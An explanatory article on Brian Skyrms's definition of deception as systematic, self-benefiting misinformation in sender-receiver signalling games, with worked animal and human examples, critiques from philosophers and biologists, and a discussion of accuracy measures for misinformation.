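# Deception as systematic misinformation in sender-receiver games

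## What is a sender-receiver game?

A sender-receiver game is a model in which one player, the sender, sees how things stand and sends a signal, and another player, the receiver, sees only the signal and acts on it. It comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others do. The philosopher Brian Skyrms has used the model to define deception, roughly as misinformation that a sender sends systematically, to its own benefit and the receiver's harm. In everyday speech, to deceive someone is to give them a false belief on purpose, but biologists use the word more widely. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, describes fireflies that use the mating signal of another species to lure its males and eat them, which looks like deception whether or not a firefly has purposes. Game theory can describe such cases without mentioning beliefs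 or intentions.

### Lewis's game

The philosopher David Lewis set out the model in his 1969 book *Convention*. He wanted to defend the idea that words have their meanings by convention, which W. V. Quine had attacked, and he started from very simple codes. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) retells one of his examples, the lantern code of the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church watches for the British army and hangs one lantern in the tower if it is coming by land and two if by sea. Paul Revere sees the lanterns but not the army, and prepares the defences to match.

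In a sender-receiver game, chance determines the *state* of the world, and each possible state has a fixed probability. The sender sees the state and sends a *signal*. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an *act*. The state and the act together determine each player's *payoff*. In the basic version, sending a signal does not reduce the sender's payoff, and signals initially have no meaning.

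A *strategy* is a rule for what a player does in every situation they might face. The sender's strategy assigns a signal to each state, and the receiver's assigns an act to each signal. Either strategy can involve chance. For example, a sender might respond to one state by sending the first signal two thirds of the time and the second signal otherwise.

Lewis's players were rational people who knew a good deal about each other. Skyrms dropped both assumptions in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). The model works equally well if some process preserves successful behaviour and eliminates unsuccessful behaviour. Planer and Godfrey-Smith list four such processes, from the least mentally demanding to the most: natural selection, trial-and-error learning, imitation of the successful, and rational choice. A payoff can therefore be a number of offspring as well as the satisfaction of a wish,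 so the model also covers monkeys' alarm calls, the dances of bees, and signalling in bacteria. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms 2008) describes how bacteria disregard low levels of a signalling molecule and respond only to concentrations at which acting is worthwhile. The state that the sender observes may still be a mental one, such as "What I want to communicate" in *Signals* (Skyrms 2008), but the model doesn't require this.

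### A worked example

Suppose two birds are feeding in a field and only one of them, the sender, can see the sky. A hawk is near 20% of the time. The sender can call or stay silent, and the other bird, the receiver, can hide or keep feeding. Both birds get a payoff of 1 if the receiver hides when a hawk is near or feeds when none is, and 0 otherwise.

Let the sender call on 90% of the occasions when a hawk is near, and on 15% of the occasions when the sky is clear. Over 100 typical occasions there will be 20 with a hawk, which produce 18 calls and 2 silences, and 80 without, which produce 12 calls and 68 silences. So 18 of the 30 calls come with a hawk. Bayes' rule is the general form of this count:

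P(state | signal) = P(signal | state) × P(state) / P(signal)

The probability of a hawk after a call is 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.6, three times the initial 0.2. After silence, it falls to 0.1 × 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.03.

These figures are called the *receiver's probabilities*. The name is a little misleading, because the receiver need not represent them. Even if the receiver is a bacterium with no beliefs, its success depends on these probabilities. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, point out that they depend only on the prior chances of the states and on the sender's strategy. When theorists write that a signal "changes" a probability, they mean that the probability given the signal differs from the probability without it.

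The receiver's *best response* is the strategy that gives it the highest average payoff, given what the sender is doing. After a call, the average payoff is 0.6 for hiding and 0.4 for feeding. After silence, it is 0.97 for feeding. So the best response is to hide after a call and feed after silence, which gives an average payoff of 0.86 per occasion, compared with 0.8 for a bird that ignores its companion and always feeds.

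The payoffs matter as much as the probabilities. If hiding from a real hawk had a payoff of 9 instead of 1, the receiver would do best to hide whenever the probability of a hawk was above 0.1, so it could be right to act on a signal that is wrong most of the time.

### Equilibrium, and what a signal means

A pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* when neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. The pair just described is not an equilibrium. The receiver hides at every call, so the sender would do better to call at every hawk and at nothing else, and both birds would then get 1 every time. This new pair is a strict equilibrium, meaning that either bird would do worse by changing strategy alone. Lewis called a pair like this, in which the act always fits the state, a *signalling system*.

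If the sender instead stays silent whatever it sees, the probability of a hawk remains 0.2, and the receiver can do no better than feed all the time, for an average payoff of 0.8. If the receiver would also ignore a call, the sender gains nothing by making one, so this is also an equilibrium, though a worse one for both birds. It is a *pooling* equilibrium, in which the sender does the same thing in every state. The encyclopedia article *Signaling Games* (2007) uses the name "babbling" for equilibria where the signal doesn't depend on the state and the act doesn't depend on the signal.

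The signalling system would give the same payoffs if it were reversed, with the sender keeping silent for a hawk and calling for a clear sky, and the receiver hiding at silence and feeding at a call. A call therefore has no meaning apart from the sender's whole strategy, including what the sender does in the other states. If the receiver has the code backwards, hiding at silence when silence means a clear sky, the signals still carry as much information about hawks, but every act is wrong.

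The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* raises a problem that any account of how a signal misinforms has to address. Suppose someone who says "dog" is pointing to a dog four times in five, and to a tree the fifth time. A learner who knows only this pattern of use has no obvious reason to call the fifth use false instead of taking the word to mean "80% likely to be a dog".

### Replicator dynamics

Birds do not work out best responses with Bayes' rule. In the evolutionary version of the game, large populations of senders and receivers meet at random, each individual has a fixed strategy, and strategies that pay more than average become more common. The standard model of this is the *replicator dynamics*. *Evolution*, a chapter of Skyrms's book *Signals*, gives it in a simple form for creatures that breed once a year:

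new share = old share × (payoff of the strategy / average payoff in the population)

Suppose every sender calls exactly when there is a hawk. Among the receivers, 10% heed the call and earn 1, and the other 90% always feed and earn 0.8. The average payoff is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. Next year the heeders' share is 0.1 × 1 / 0.82, or about 12.2%. The year after, it is 14.8%, and by the tenth year heeders are in the majority. The shares shift even though no bird learns anything or changes its behavior. The same equation describes imitation if individuals copy behavior that they see earning higher payoffs for others.

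Selection doesn't always lead to a signalling system. Skyrms reports in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* that it does so from almost any starting mix when there are two equally likely states. But it can fail when one state has a probability of 90%. Receivers who ignore the signals and always do the act that suits the common state earn 0.9 on average. If half the senders always send one signal and half always send the other, a newcomer who acts on signals earns only 0.5, and the newcomer's strategy dies out. A little random mutation prevents this failure if the states' probabilities are closer to equal. For small and equal mutation rates in senders and receivers, the mathematician Josef Hofbauer and the philosopher Simon Huttegger put the dividing line at a probability between 0.78 and 0.79 for the more common state.

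### Common, opposed and mixed interests

So far both birds have wanted the same thing. In *Communication and Common Interest*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) say that two players have complete common interest when they rank the receiver's possible acts in the same order in every state. They are in complete conflict when one player's ranking is the reverse of the other's in every state. Everything in between is partial common interest, also known as mixed interests.

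When the sender and receiver have complete common interest, the sender has no motive to mislead, because an act that is worse for the receiver is also worse for the sender.

At the other extreme, suppose that the sender has food in one of two places, with equal chances, and the receiver may search one of them. If the receiver finds the food, it gets 1 and the sender gets 0. Otherwise, the sender gets 1 and the receiver gets 0. Any signal that moved the receiver's probability away from one half would let it find the food more than half the time, leaving the sender with an average payoff below one half. But the sender can always get one half by sending the same signal wherever the food is, because the receiver's search then doesn't depend on the food's location. The sender would therefore do better by abandoning any informative strategy, so no pair of strategies with informative signals is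 an equilibrium.

With a small adjustment, the argument applies to every game in which the two payoffs add up to a constant, so that one player's gain is the other's loss. The sender can limit the receiver to the payoff it would get without signals by always sending the same signal. Signals may still carry information in such an equilibrium, but that information doesn't raise the receiver's payoff. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare state that every equilibrium gives the players the same payoffs as babbling.

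This result concerns equilibria, and populations need not reach one. In *Some dynamics of signaling games*, Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2014) describe populations with fully opposed interests that never settle under the replicator dynamics, and whose signals keep carrying varying amounts of information.

Signals can carry information at equilibrium even when sender and receiver rank the acts in opposite orders. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez searched thousands of randomly generated games by computer and found a few in which the rankings were reversed in every state but receivers still used informative signals at equilibrium. In a simplified game of this sort that they built by hand, sender and receiver disagree about the best act in one state, but a compromise act gives each a payoff of 5, compared with 6 from its favourite, so their interests are not entirely opposed even though their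 rankings are. Such games are rare, and the share of games with an informative equilibrium rises steadily with the degree of common interest. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, found the same rise when they ran the replicator dynamics on games of the same kind.

In most of the interesting cases, the sender's and receiver's interests partly align and partly conflict. Huttegger and colleagues analyse a game in which the receiver wants to match its act to the state and the sender wants the same act whatever the state. For example, a chick begging from a parent wants to be fed whether or not it is needy, but the parent wants to feed it only if it is. If the chick is needy on 40% of occasions, the following payoffs (the chick's first, then the parent's) reproduce the averages that Huttegger and colleagues give.

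| | Parent feeds | Parent does not feed |
|---|---|---|
| Chick is needy | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Chick is not needy | 1, 0 | 0.8, 1 |

If the chick begs only when needy and the parent responds, the chick averages 0.88 and the parent 1. If the chick begged all the time, it would average 1 as long as the parent kept responding, but the parent's average would fall to 0.4. The parent would then do better never to feed the chick, which would give the parent 0.6 and the chick 0.48. Pooling is the only kind of equilibrium in this game, and it leaves the chick much worse off than honest begging would.

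Suppose, though, that the chick begs whenever it is needy and on half of the occasions when it is not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a begging chick is needy is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or about 0.57, so the parent's best response is still to feed it. This earns the parent 0.7, which is less than the 1 it would get from an honest chick but more than the 0.6 it would get by ignoring the begging. The chick gets 0.94, up from 0.88. The parent keeps responding because the chick begs whenever it is needy, and the chick exploits that response by also begging when it is not. Mixed interests make this deception possible. Under fully opposed interests the receiver has no settled reason to respond, and under common interests the sender does not benefit from a mistaken response.

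In this costless game the half-honest chick is still not at equilibrium, because begging more would increase its payoff. A cost to the signal might limit the begging. Huttegger and colleagues discuss costly signalling games, including a well-known one about parents and offspring, that have what they call a hybrid equilibrium, in which senders use the signal sometimes reliably and sometimes unreliably, and receivers respond to it only some of the time. In simulations, a substantial share of starting populations evolved towards this equilibrium, and surprisingly few evolved towards fully honest signalling.

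## What are the three components of deception?

Skyrms's definition of deception in the 2010 book *Signals* has three components: the signal carries misinformation, the sender sends it systematically, and it "benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver". By this definition, the half-honest chick deceives its parent when it begs without being needy. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of some other state.

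The chick's begging has all three features. It raises the probability that the chick is needy when the chick is not. The chick does this as a regular part of its strategy. The chick gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 0.8 it would get if the parent knew the truth, and the parent gets 0 instead of 1. When the chick really is needy, the same begging moves the probability towards the truth and deceives nobody. Under this definition, whether a signal is deceptive therefore depends on the state in which it is sent.

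### The traditional definition

Philosophers have mostly written about deception between people, and have defined it by the deceiver's intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Thomas Carson's version also covers people who have no idea whether what they say is true. Under this version, Michael deceives Gertrude if he persuades her that a dangerous bridge is safe while knowing nothing about its condition. James Mahon's version requires the deceiver to cause the false belief by means of evidence. Writing a book that purports to prove that there are vampires in England could deceive a reader, but implanting the same belief by brain surgery would not be deception.

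The intention requirement excludes honest mistakes from deception. Suppose Steffi wrongly believes that there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so. She has caused Paul to have a false belief. Some philosophers would call this deception, but Carson and many others say that Steffi misled Paul without deceiving him.

In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Peter Lewis argue that the traditional definition is too narrow for two reasons. First, a signal can mislead without producing a belief. A big bet in poker may not convince an opponent that the player has a strong hand, but it may create enough doubt to make the opponent fold. Second, many misleading signals have no intention behind them. Fireflies and butterflies have evolved signals and appearances that mislead predators or prey, but they are not sophisticated enough to have intentions about what another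 animal believes.

Skyrms wanted a theory that would work even "where no plausible account of mental life is available". The definition therefore replaces the false belief with a shift in the receiver's probabilities, and the intention with a benefit to the sender. Fallis and Lewis explain why a benefit can replace an intention. If a sender gains from misleading a receiver, something, such as selection, reinforces the behavior, so the receiver is not misled by accident.

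Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, describe the choice of whether to include intentions in an account of deception as a dilemma. Without intentions, it is hard to distinguish deception from error, but an account that includes them cannot cover the firefly. Biologists escape the dilemma by appealing to costs and benefits. Artiga and Paternotte consider this appeal a core commitment of the biological definitions, because without it any misinforming signal would count as deceptive.

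### The biologists' definitions

The same problem led biologists to add a benefit to their own definitions. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, start from Robert Mitchell's 1986 definition. On this definition, deception occurs when a receiver registers a signal and responds in a way that would be appropriate if the signal meant X, but X is not the case. For example, one animal gives an alarm call and another flees, but there is no predator. We can infer that the call means "predator" because animals usually give it when a predator is near and fleeing is the right response to one.

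Mitchell saw that this definition also covers an animal that gives the alarm by mistake. Searcy and Nowicki therefore add that the receiver's response must benefit the signaller, meaning that it must increase the share of the signaller's genes in later generations. If an animal gives the call when there is no predator and gains nothing, they call it "error". They do not ask whether the caller intends anything, since a false alarm has the same harms and benefits either way. Biologists call this *functional deception*, as opposed to *intentional deception*.

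Unlike Searcy and Nowicki, John Maynard Smith and David Harper require the receiver to lose something. In *Animal Signals* (2003), they consider a signal that animals give in more than one circumstance and that always produces the same response. Receivers usually benefit from responding, but deception can occur if, in another circumstance, "the same response benefits the sender at the receiver's expense". Birch argues in *Altruistic Deception* (2019) that their definition needs the receiver's loss, because otherwise it would cover any signal that animals use in two circumstances to everyone's advantage.

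Maynard Smith and Harper's definition does not mention what the signal means, and Birch counts this in its favor. Birch thinks Searcy and Nowicki's definition, which does mention meaning, classifies too many signals as deceptive. Fleeing would be an appropriate response to an alarm call if the call meant that poachers were coming, but a call isn't deceptive just because there are no poachers. Whether it is deceptive depends on what it actually means, and Searcy and Nowicki's definition gives no rule for working that out.

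Skyrms's definition resembles Maynard Smith and Harper's in its last component but replaces meaning with probabilities. Skyrms later returned to meaning. In *Propositional content in signals*, Skyrms and Barrett (2019) suggest that biologists read a signal's meaning from the contexts in which sender and receiver have common interests. Biologists can then call a predatory firefly's mating signal false, even though the signal's statistics also reflect the predators' use of it.

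### What each component excludes

The misinformation component excludes signals that don't change the probabilities, even if the sender benefits from them. Suppose the chick is needy 60% of the time but always begs. The parent does best by always feeding it, which gives the parent an average payoff of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for never feeding it. When the chick isn't needy, it gains from being fed (1 instead of 0.8) and the parent loses (0 instead of 1). But the begging leaves the probability of need at 0.6, so it doesn't misinform the parent and, by Skyrms's definition, doesn't deceive it.

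The word "systematically" excludes accidents. The definition doesn't explain the word, and readers have interpreted it differently. For Birch, a signal is systematic if it is part of the sender's strategy, a pattern of the form "in this context, do that" which can pass between generations by genes or by learning. A one-off call with no such pattern behind it doesn't count. Artiga and Paternotte apply the word to the payoffs instead, so that the sender systematically gains from signals of this type and the receiver systematically loses. A sender that regularly misinforms but only occasionally benefits would meet Birch's version and might not meet theirs. Fallis and Lewis omit the word from their summary of Skyrms's view and rely on the sender's benefit to rule out accidents.

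The benefit to the sender is also needed because Skyrms's notion of misinformation is very broad. Suppose that there are three equally likely states and only two signals, and that both players get 10 if the receiver's act matches the state and 0 otherwise. The sender uses the first signal for states 1 and 2 and the second for state 3, and the receiver responds to the first signal with the act that suits state 1. In state 2, the first signal raises the probability of state 1 from 1/3 to 1/2. This is misinformation, because state 1 is not the actual state. But the sender gets 0, and would have got 10 if the receiver had known the state. It has too few signals to distinguish all three states, and it gains nothing from the confusion. Birch describes such signals as useful but ambiguous, and thinks Skyrms's further conditions are meant to keep them from counting as deception.

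The last part of the definition requires that the misinformation leave the receiver worse off. Skyrms did not insist on this condition, writing, "I do not think that much hangs on the choice." According to Birch, Skyrms suggests distinguishing weak deception, which only has to benefit the sender, from strong deception, which also harms the receiver.

### Skyrms's three-state game

A game from *Signals* with three equally likely states illustrates the whole test. Fallis and Lewis describe it using an imaginary species whose females are terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic. A female signals her type to a male, who then chooses whether they will mate on dry land, in the water or on the beach. The table gives the female's payoff first and then the male's.

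| | Act 1: dry land | Act 2: water | Act 3: beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1: terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| State 2: amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| State 3: aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

If the female is aquatic, both she and the male do best in the water. If she is terrestrial or amphibious, she does best on the beach, but the male would rather take a terrestrial female to dry land and an amphibious one to the water.

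Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal and aquatic females send a different one. After the shared signal, the male's probabilities for the three states are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Dry land and water would each give him an average payoff of 5, and the beach would give him 8, so he chooses the beach. After the other signal, he knows the female is aquatic and chooses the water, for a payoff of 10. This is an equilibrium because the male is making his best response and the female gets 10, the highest payoff in the table, in every state.

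Now apply the definition to the shared signal when an amphibious female sends it, in state 2.

- It raises the probability of state 1, which is not the actual state, from 1/3 to 1/2. By Skyrms's definition this is misinformation, even though the probability of state 2 rises just as much.
- Amphibious females always send this signal, and none of them could do better by changing, so it is systematic.
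- The female gets 10. If the male had known her type he would have chosen the water, and she would have got 2.
- The male gets 8, and would have got 10 if he had known.

So the signal is deceptive by Skyrms's test. The same holds in state 1, with the roles of states 1 and 2 reversed. In state 3, the signal gives the male exactly the information he needs, so it deceives nobody. Skyrms calls the shared signal a half-truth. Godfrey-Smith disagrees that it is deceptive, as does Fallis in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015). Both think the signal withholds information without misleading the male.

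Both payoff comparisons are with a male who knows the state for certain. Skyrms doesn't spell this out in the definition, but Fallis and Lewis find that it is the comparison he uses. Artiga and Paternotte, following the philosopher Gregory McWhirter, put it in symbols. Let q be the actual state, a the act that the receiver chooses after the signal, and b the act that is best for the receiver in state q. If π stands for a player's payoff, the conditions are:

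sender benefit: π_sender(q, a) > π_sender(q, b)

receiver expense: π_receiver(q, a) < π_receiver(q, b)

In state 2 of the example, a is the beach and b is the water. The two conditions are closely linked. If the sender gains, a and b must be different acts. Since b is the receiver's best act, the receiver must then lose, unless a ties with b for best. With this comparison, requiring the receiver to lose adds almost nothing to requiring the sender to gain, which fits Skyrms's remark that including the receiver's loss matters little. With other comparisons, one condition can hold without the other. For example, the male averages 8.7 with these signals, compared with 6.7 if he had no signals.

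### Applying the components to cases

Five cases show how the components work together:

- *Misperception.* A monkey mistakes a harmless shape for a predator and gives an alarm call.
- *A biased instrument.* A bathroom scale always reads two kilos light.
- *A white lie.* A teacher tells a student that the student's essay is not the worst in the class, when it is.
- *A failed bluff.* A poker player with a weak hand bets heavily, and the opponent calls the bet and wins.
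- *A false alarm.* A monkey gives an alarm call when it has seen no predator, and takes the food that the others leave behind.

| Case | Misinforms? | Systematic? | Sender gains? | Receiver loses? | Deception by Skyrms's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misperception | Yes | No | Not usually | Yes | No |
| Biased instrument | Disputed | Disputed | No | Disputed | No |
| White lie | Yes | Yes, if habitual | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
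| Failed bluff | Yes | Yes, if part of a strategy | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| False alarm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A mistaken monkey might happen to profit if the others run off and leave it the food. This would still not be deception, because the monkey would have called even if there had been no food to take.

Whether the scale misinforms anyone depends on how we calculate the probabilities. If we use the behavior of this particular scale, a reading of 70 makes it certain that the true weight is 72, so the reading doesn't misinform, and an owner who is used to the scale loses nothing. If we use bathroom scales in general, it does misinform. McWhirter takes the second approach with senders, and assumes that a receiver knows only how the average sender behaves. It is also unclear whether the fault is systematic, since it recurs at every weighing but nobody keeps it up for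 any reason. Either way, the scale doesn't count as deceptive, because it has nothing to gain. But if a butcher keeps a scale that reads heavy because it brings in money, the butcher is the sender and gains from each customer who trusts the reading.

White lies count as deception under some of these definitions but not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats them as intentionally deceptive, so they fit the traditional definition if the hearer believes them. Searcy and Nowicki's definition can include a white lie that also benefits the person who tells it, and Birch notes that people sometimes tell one just to avoid an awkward conversation. Maynard Smith and Harper's definition excludes any white lie that leaves the hearer no worse off. Under Skyrms's definition, the answer depends on whether the receiver has to lose something and on what counts as a loss, since the student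 may be happier for the lie but miss a reason to rewrite the essay.

The failed bluff raises the question of whether deception has to succeed. In ordinary English it does, since someone who doesn't believe a lie hasn't been deceived by it. Birch's definition follows this usage and requires the signal to produce a response. Skyrms's misinformation component doesn't require one, because the bet raises the probability of a strong hand whatever the opponent then does. The payoff components are harder to satisfy, because an opponent who knew the player's cards would also have called. Compared with that case, the bluffer gains nothing and the opponent loses nothing on this occasion. But a policy of occasional bluffing may well be profitable over a whole evening. Artiga and Paternotte distinguish theorists who require a gain and a loss in every instance of deception from those who require only that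 each instance belong to a pattern with such gains and losses.

The false alarm is the clearest of the five cases, but individual false alarms often fail too. Skyrms and Barrett describe an experiment in which Brandon Wheeler put pieces of banana on platforms for wild capuchin monkeys. Low-ranking monkeys gave alarm calls that Wheeler classed as deceptive, and nearby dominant monkeys fled in response about 40% of the time. When they did, the caller got more food about 70% of the time, so about 28 in every 100 false alarms got the caller more food. If every deceptive call had to benefit the caller, the other 72 would not be deceptive, even though the monkeys gave them in the same circumstances and as part of the same pattern.

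## When does a signal misinform?

A signal misinforms under Skyrms's test if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of another state. When only two states are possible, a signal that does one also does the other, because the two probabilities add up to 1. An alarm call under a clear sky raises the probability of a hawk and lowers the probability of a clear sky by the same amount. With three or more states, a signal can raise the probabilities of both the actual state and another state by lowering the probability of a third. The main objections to the test concern signals of this kind.

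### Trouble with three states

Fallis and Lewis imagine a receiver who has no idea which of three states is actual, and so assigns them probabilities (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). State 1 is the actual state. One piece of evidence moves the probabilities to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), and another then moves them to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).

Skyrms's test counts the move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) as misleading because it raises the probability of state 2, which is false. It also counts the next move, to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), as misleading because the probability of state 3, also false, rises from 1/5 to 1/4. Yet together the two moves raise the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 1/2 and lower that of each false state to 1/4, which is an improvement even by Skyrms's standard. The test can also count both a move and its exact reversal as misleading, since going from (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) back to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) raises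 the probability of state 3 from 1/5 to 1/3.

Fallis and Lewis grant that this is strange but not contradictory. Two pieces of evidence can each mislead alone and still inform together. But this usually happens because the later piece doesn't mislead someone who already has the earlier one. Here, the later piece is misleading by Skyrms's test even for a receiver who has both.

Their other example is a shell game. A performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and a passer-by turns over the third cup and finds nothing. The passer-by's probabilities for the three cups go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). One of the two remaining cups is also empty, and its probability has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. By Skyrms's test, looking under an empty cup has therefore misled the passer-by. Fallis and Lewis think this can't be right, since ruling out a false possibility can hardly take anyone further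 from the truth.

Skyrms might reply that a signal can inform and misinform at once. Godfrey-Smith reads the definition this way and expects many signals to do both. The empty cup would then carry information about the third location and misinformation about one of the others, without paradox. However, with three or more states, almost any signal that stops short of revealing the truth could contain some misinformation. The misinformation component would then do little to separate deception from ordinary incomplete information, and the other components would have to do so.

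### Measuring accuracy

Fallis and Lewis keep Skyrms's idea that misinformation moves probabilities away from the truth, but they apply it to all the probabilities taken together. In their version, a signal misinforms if it makes the probabilities less accurate overall. Formal epistemologists, who study belief and evidence mathematically, have proposed several measures of accuracy. Two common ones are:

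logarithmic score = −log₂ P(actual state)

Brier score = sum over all states of (probability of the state − truth value of the state)²

The truth value is 1 for the actual state and 0 for every other state. Both scores measure inaccuracy, so lower is better, and a receiver who is certain of the truth scores 0. Some definitions, such as the one in *Accuracy and the Imps*, divide the Brier score by the number of items, which doesn't change the comparisons here.

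For example, if state 1 is actual and the probabilities are (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), the logarithmic score is −log₂ 0.4, or 1.32. The Brier score is 0.6² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.56. The scores for the cases so far, with state 1 actual throughout, are:

| Probabilities | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.58 | 0.67 |
| (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) | 1.32 | 0.56 |
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 1.00 | 0.38 |
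| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Each step of the sequence is now an improvement by both scores, and so is looking under the empty cup. The paradox has gone.

The logarithmic score is close to Skyrms's own approach. Skyrms measures the information in a signal with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Godfrey-Smith points out that if one set is the truth, with probability 1 for the actual state, the divergence reduces to the logarithmic score. If the probabilities after a signal are (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and state 2 is actual, the signal's distance from the truth is −log₂ 0.5, or one bit. Under this score, a signal would misinform if it lowered the probability of the actual state. Raising the probability of a false state, the other half of Skyrms's test, would no longer be enough.

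Some signals in Skyrms's mating game do misinform by this standard. Suppose terrestrial females send signal T 7/9 of the time and signal A the other 2/9, amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females have their own signal. After T, the male's probabilities are 7/9 for terrestrial, 2/9 for amphibious and 0 for aquatic. He still does best on the beach, where his average payoff is 8, against 7.8 on dry land. But when an amphibious female sends T, the probability he assigns to her actual type falls from 1/3 to 2/9. His logarithmic score worsens from 1.58 to 2.17 and his Brier score from 0.67 to 1.21.

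Fallis and Lewis show, without relying on either score, that (7/9, 2/9, 0) is less accurate here than (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). They compare both with (2/3, 1/3, 0), which is more accurate than (7/9, 2/9, 0) because it gives the true state, state 2, a higher probability and gives no false state a higher one. But (2/3, 1/3, 0) is no more accurate than (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Both give state 2 the same probability, and Fallis and Lewis argue that if it matters at all how the rest is divided between the false states, an even split is better than putting it all on one.

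### When the scores disagree

A signal can misinform by the logarithmic score but inform by the Brier score. Suppose state 1 is actual and a signal moves the receiver's probabilities from (0.30, 0.65, 0.05) to (0.29, 0.355, 0.355). A sender could produce this shift by sending the signal always in state 3, about 14% of the time in state 1 and about 8% of the time in state 2. The logarithmic score goes from 1.74 to 1.79, which is slightly worse, because the probability of the true state falls by 0.01. The Brier score goes from 0.915 to 0.756, which is much better, because the receiver no longer puts most of the probability on state 2, which is false.

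The Brier score can also worsen while the logarithmic score improves. Suppose the ball in the shell game is under the first cup, but the passer-by thinks it is probably under the second and starts with probabilities of (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). Turning over the empty third cup changes these to (1/7, 6/7, 0). The logarithmic score improves from 3.32 to 2.81, but the Brier score worsens from 1.26 to 1.47 because the passer-by has become more confident in the wrong cup. If misinformation meant a worse Brier score, turning over the empty cup would once again misinform the passer-by.

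Fallis and Lewis have argued elsewhere that cases of this kind disqualify the Brier score as a measure of accuracy. In later work, Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024) discuss a historical example, an experiment that counted against the hypothesis that the liver continuously produces blood, and they note that the Brier score is the most popular measure in the literature. Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, calls their conclusions somewhat hasty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two arguments in favor of the Brier score, one by Leitgeb and Pettigrew and one by D'Agostino and Sinigaglia. Each tries to characterize measures of inaccuracy in a way that singles it out.

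*Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* points out that some falsehoods are closer to the truth than others. If the temperature tomorrow will be 20 degrees, a forecast that puts most of its probability on 21 is better than one that puts it on −5, even if both give 20 the same chance. Neither score takes account of this, and the paper recommends weighted scores that do. Closeness also matters to the argument about (7/9, 2/9, 0), because concentrating probability on one false state might be an improvement if that state is close to the true one.

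The philosopher Benjamin Levinstein explains such scores in terms of decisions. The less accurate someone's probabilities are, the more likely they are to make a bad decision. Averaging the losses over all the decisions they might face gives a measure of inaccuracy, and a different range of decisions can give a different measure. In a sender-receiver game the receiver faces only one kind of decision, so applying this approach could mean measuring accuracy by the receiver's payoffs. Misinforming the receiver would then amount to making it choose badly, and Skyrms's definition would no longer have separate components for misinformation and for the receiver's loss.

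In their paper on deceptive signalling, Fallis and Lewis don't choose a measure of misinformation, because every proposed measure gives the same result for the examples they need. They accept that they can therefore identify clear cases of misinformation but can't yet define it completely.

### Half-truths and universal deception

The choice between Skyrms's test and an accuracy test matters for a claim Skyrms makes against Immanuel Kant. Kant argued in the *Groundwork* that if everyone lied whenever it was to their advantage, the practice would be self-defeating. Other philosophers had already replied that universal deception involves no logical contradiction. Skyrms goes further and claims that universal deception can be an equilibrium, so a population could keep deceiving in every state indefinitely.

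In the unmodified mating game, aquatic females don't deceive anyone. According to Fallis and Lewis, Skyrms's example against Kant is a modified version in which every signal rules out some false states and thereby raises the probability of others. Such a game needs only four equally likely states. States 1 and 2 have the same payoffs as the terrestrial and amphibious rows of the mating game, and states 3 and 4 repeat the pattern with three acts of their own. Each act has a payoff of zero in the other pair of states. The sender uses one signal for states 1 and 2 and another for states 3 and 4, and the receiver responds to each with the compromise act for that pair.

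This is an equilibrium because the sender gets 10 in every state, the most it can get, and the receiver gets 8, more than the average of 5 it would get by betting on one state of the pair. In every state, the signal raises the probability of a false state from 1/4 to 1/2, and the sender gains and the receiver loses as much as in the mating game. So by Skyrms's definition the sender always deceives. But both accuracy scores improve every time, the logarithmic score from 2 to 1 and the Brier score from 0.75 to 0.5. Without signals, the receiver would average only 4. It is odd to say that the receiver is always deceived when the signals always bring it closer to the truth and double its payoff.

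Godfrey-Smith denies that the shared signal in the mating game is a half-truth. He argues that it means only that the state is 1 or 2, which is true, and that saying less than one knows is not deceiving. As he puts it, "To tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth." In ordinary speech, half-truths can deceive, and Fallis, in *Lying and omissions*, counts them among the omissions that can be just as misleading as outright lies. For example, a seller might say truthfully that a car has had one owner but leave out that the owner was a taxi firm. The buyer is misled because he takes the statement as a sign of light use. In Skyrms's game, the receiver's probabilities already reflect everything the sender does with the signal, so the male draws no false conclusion from what the female leaves out.

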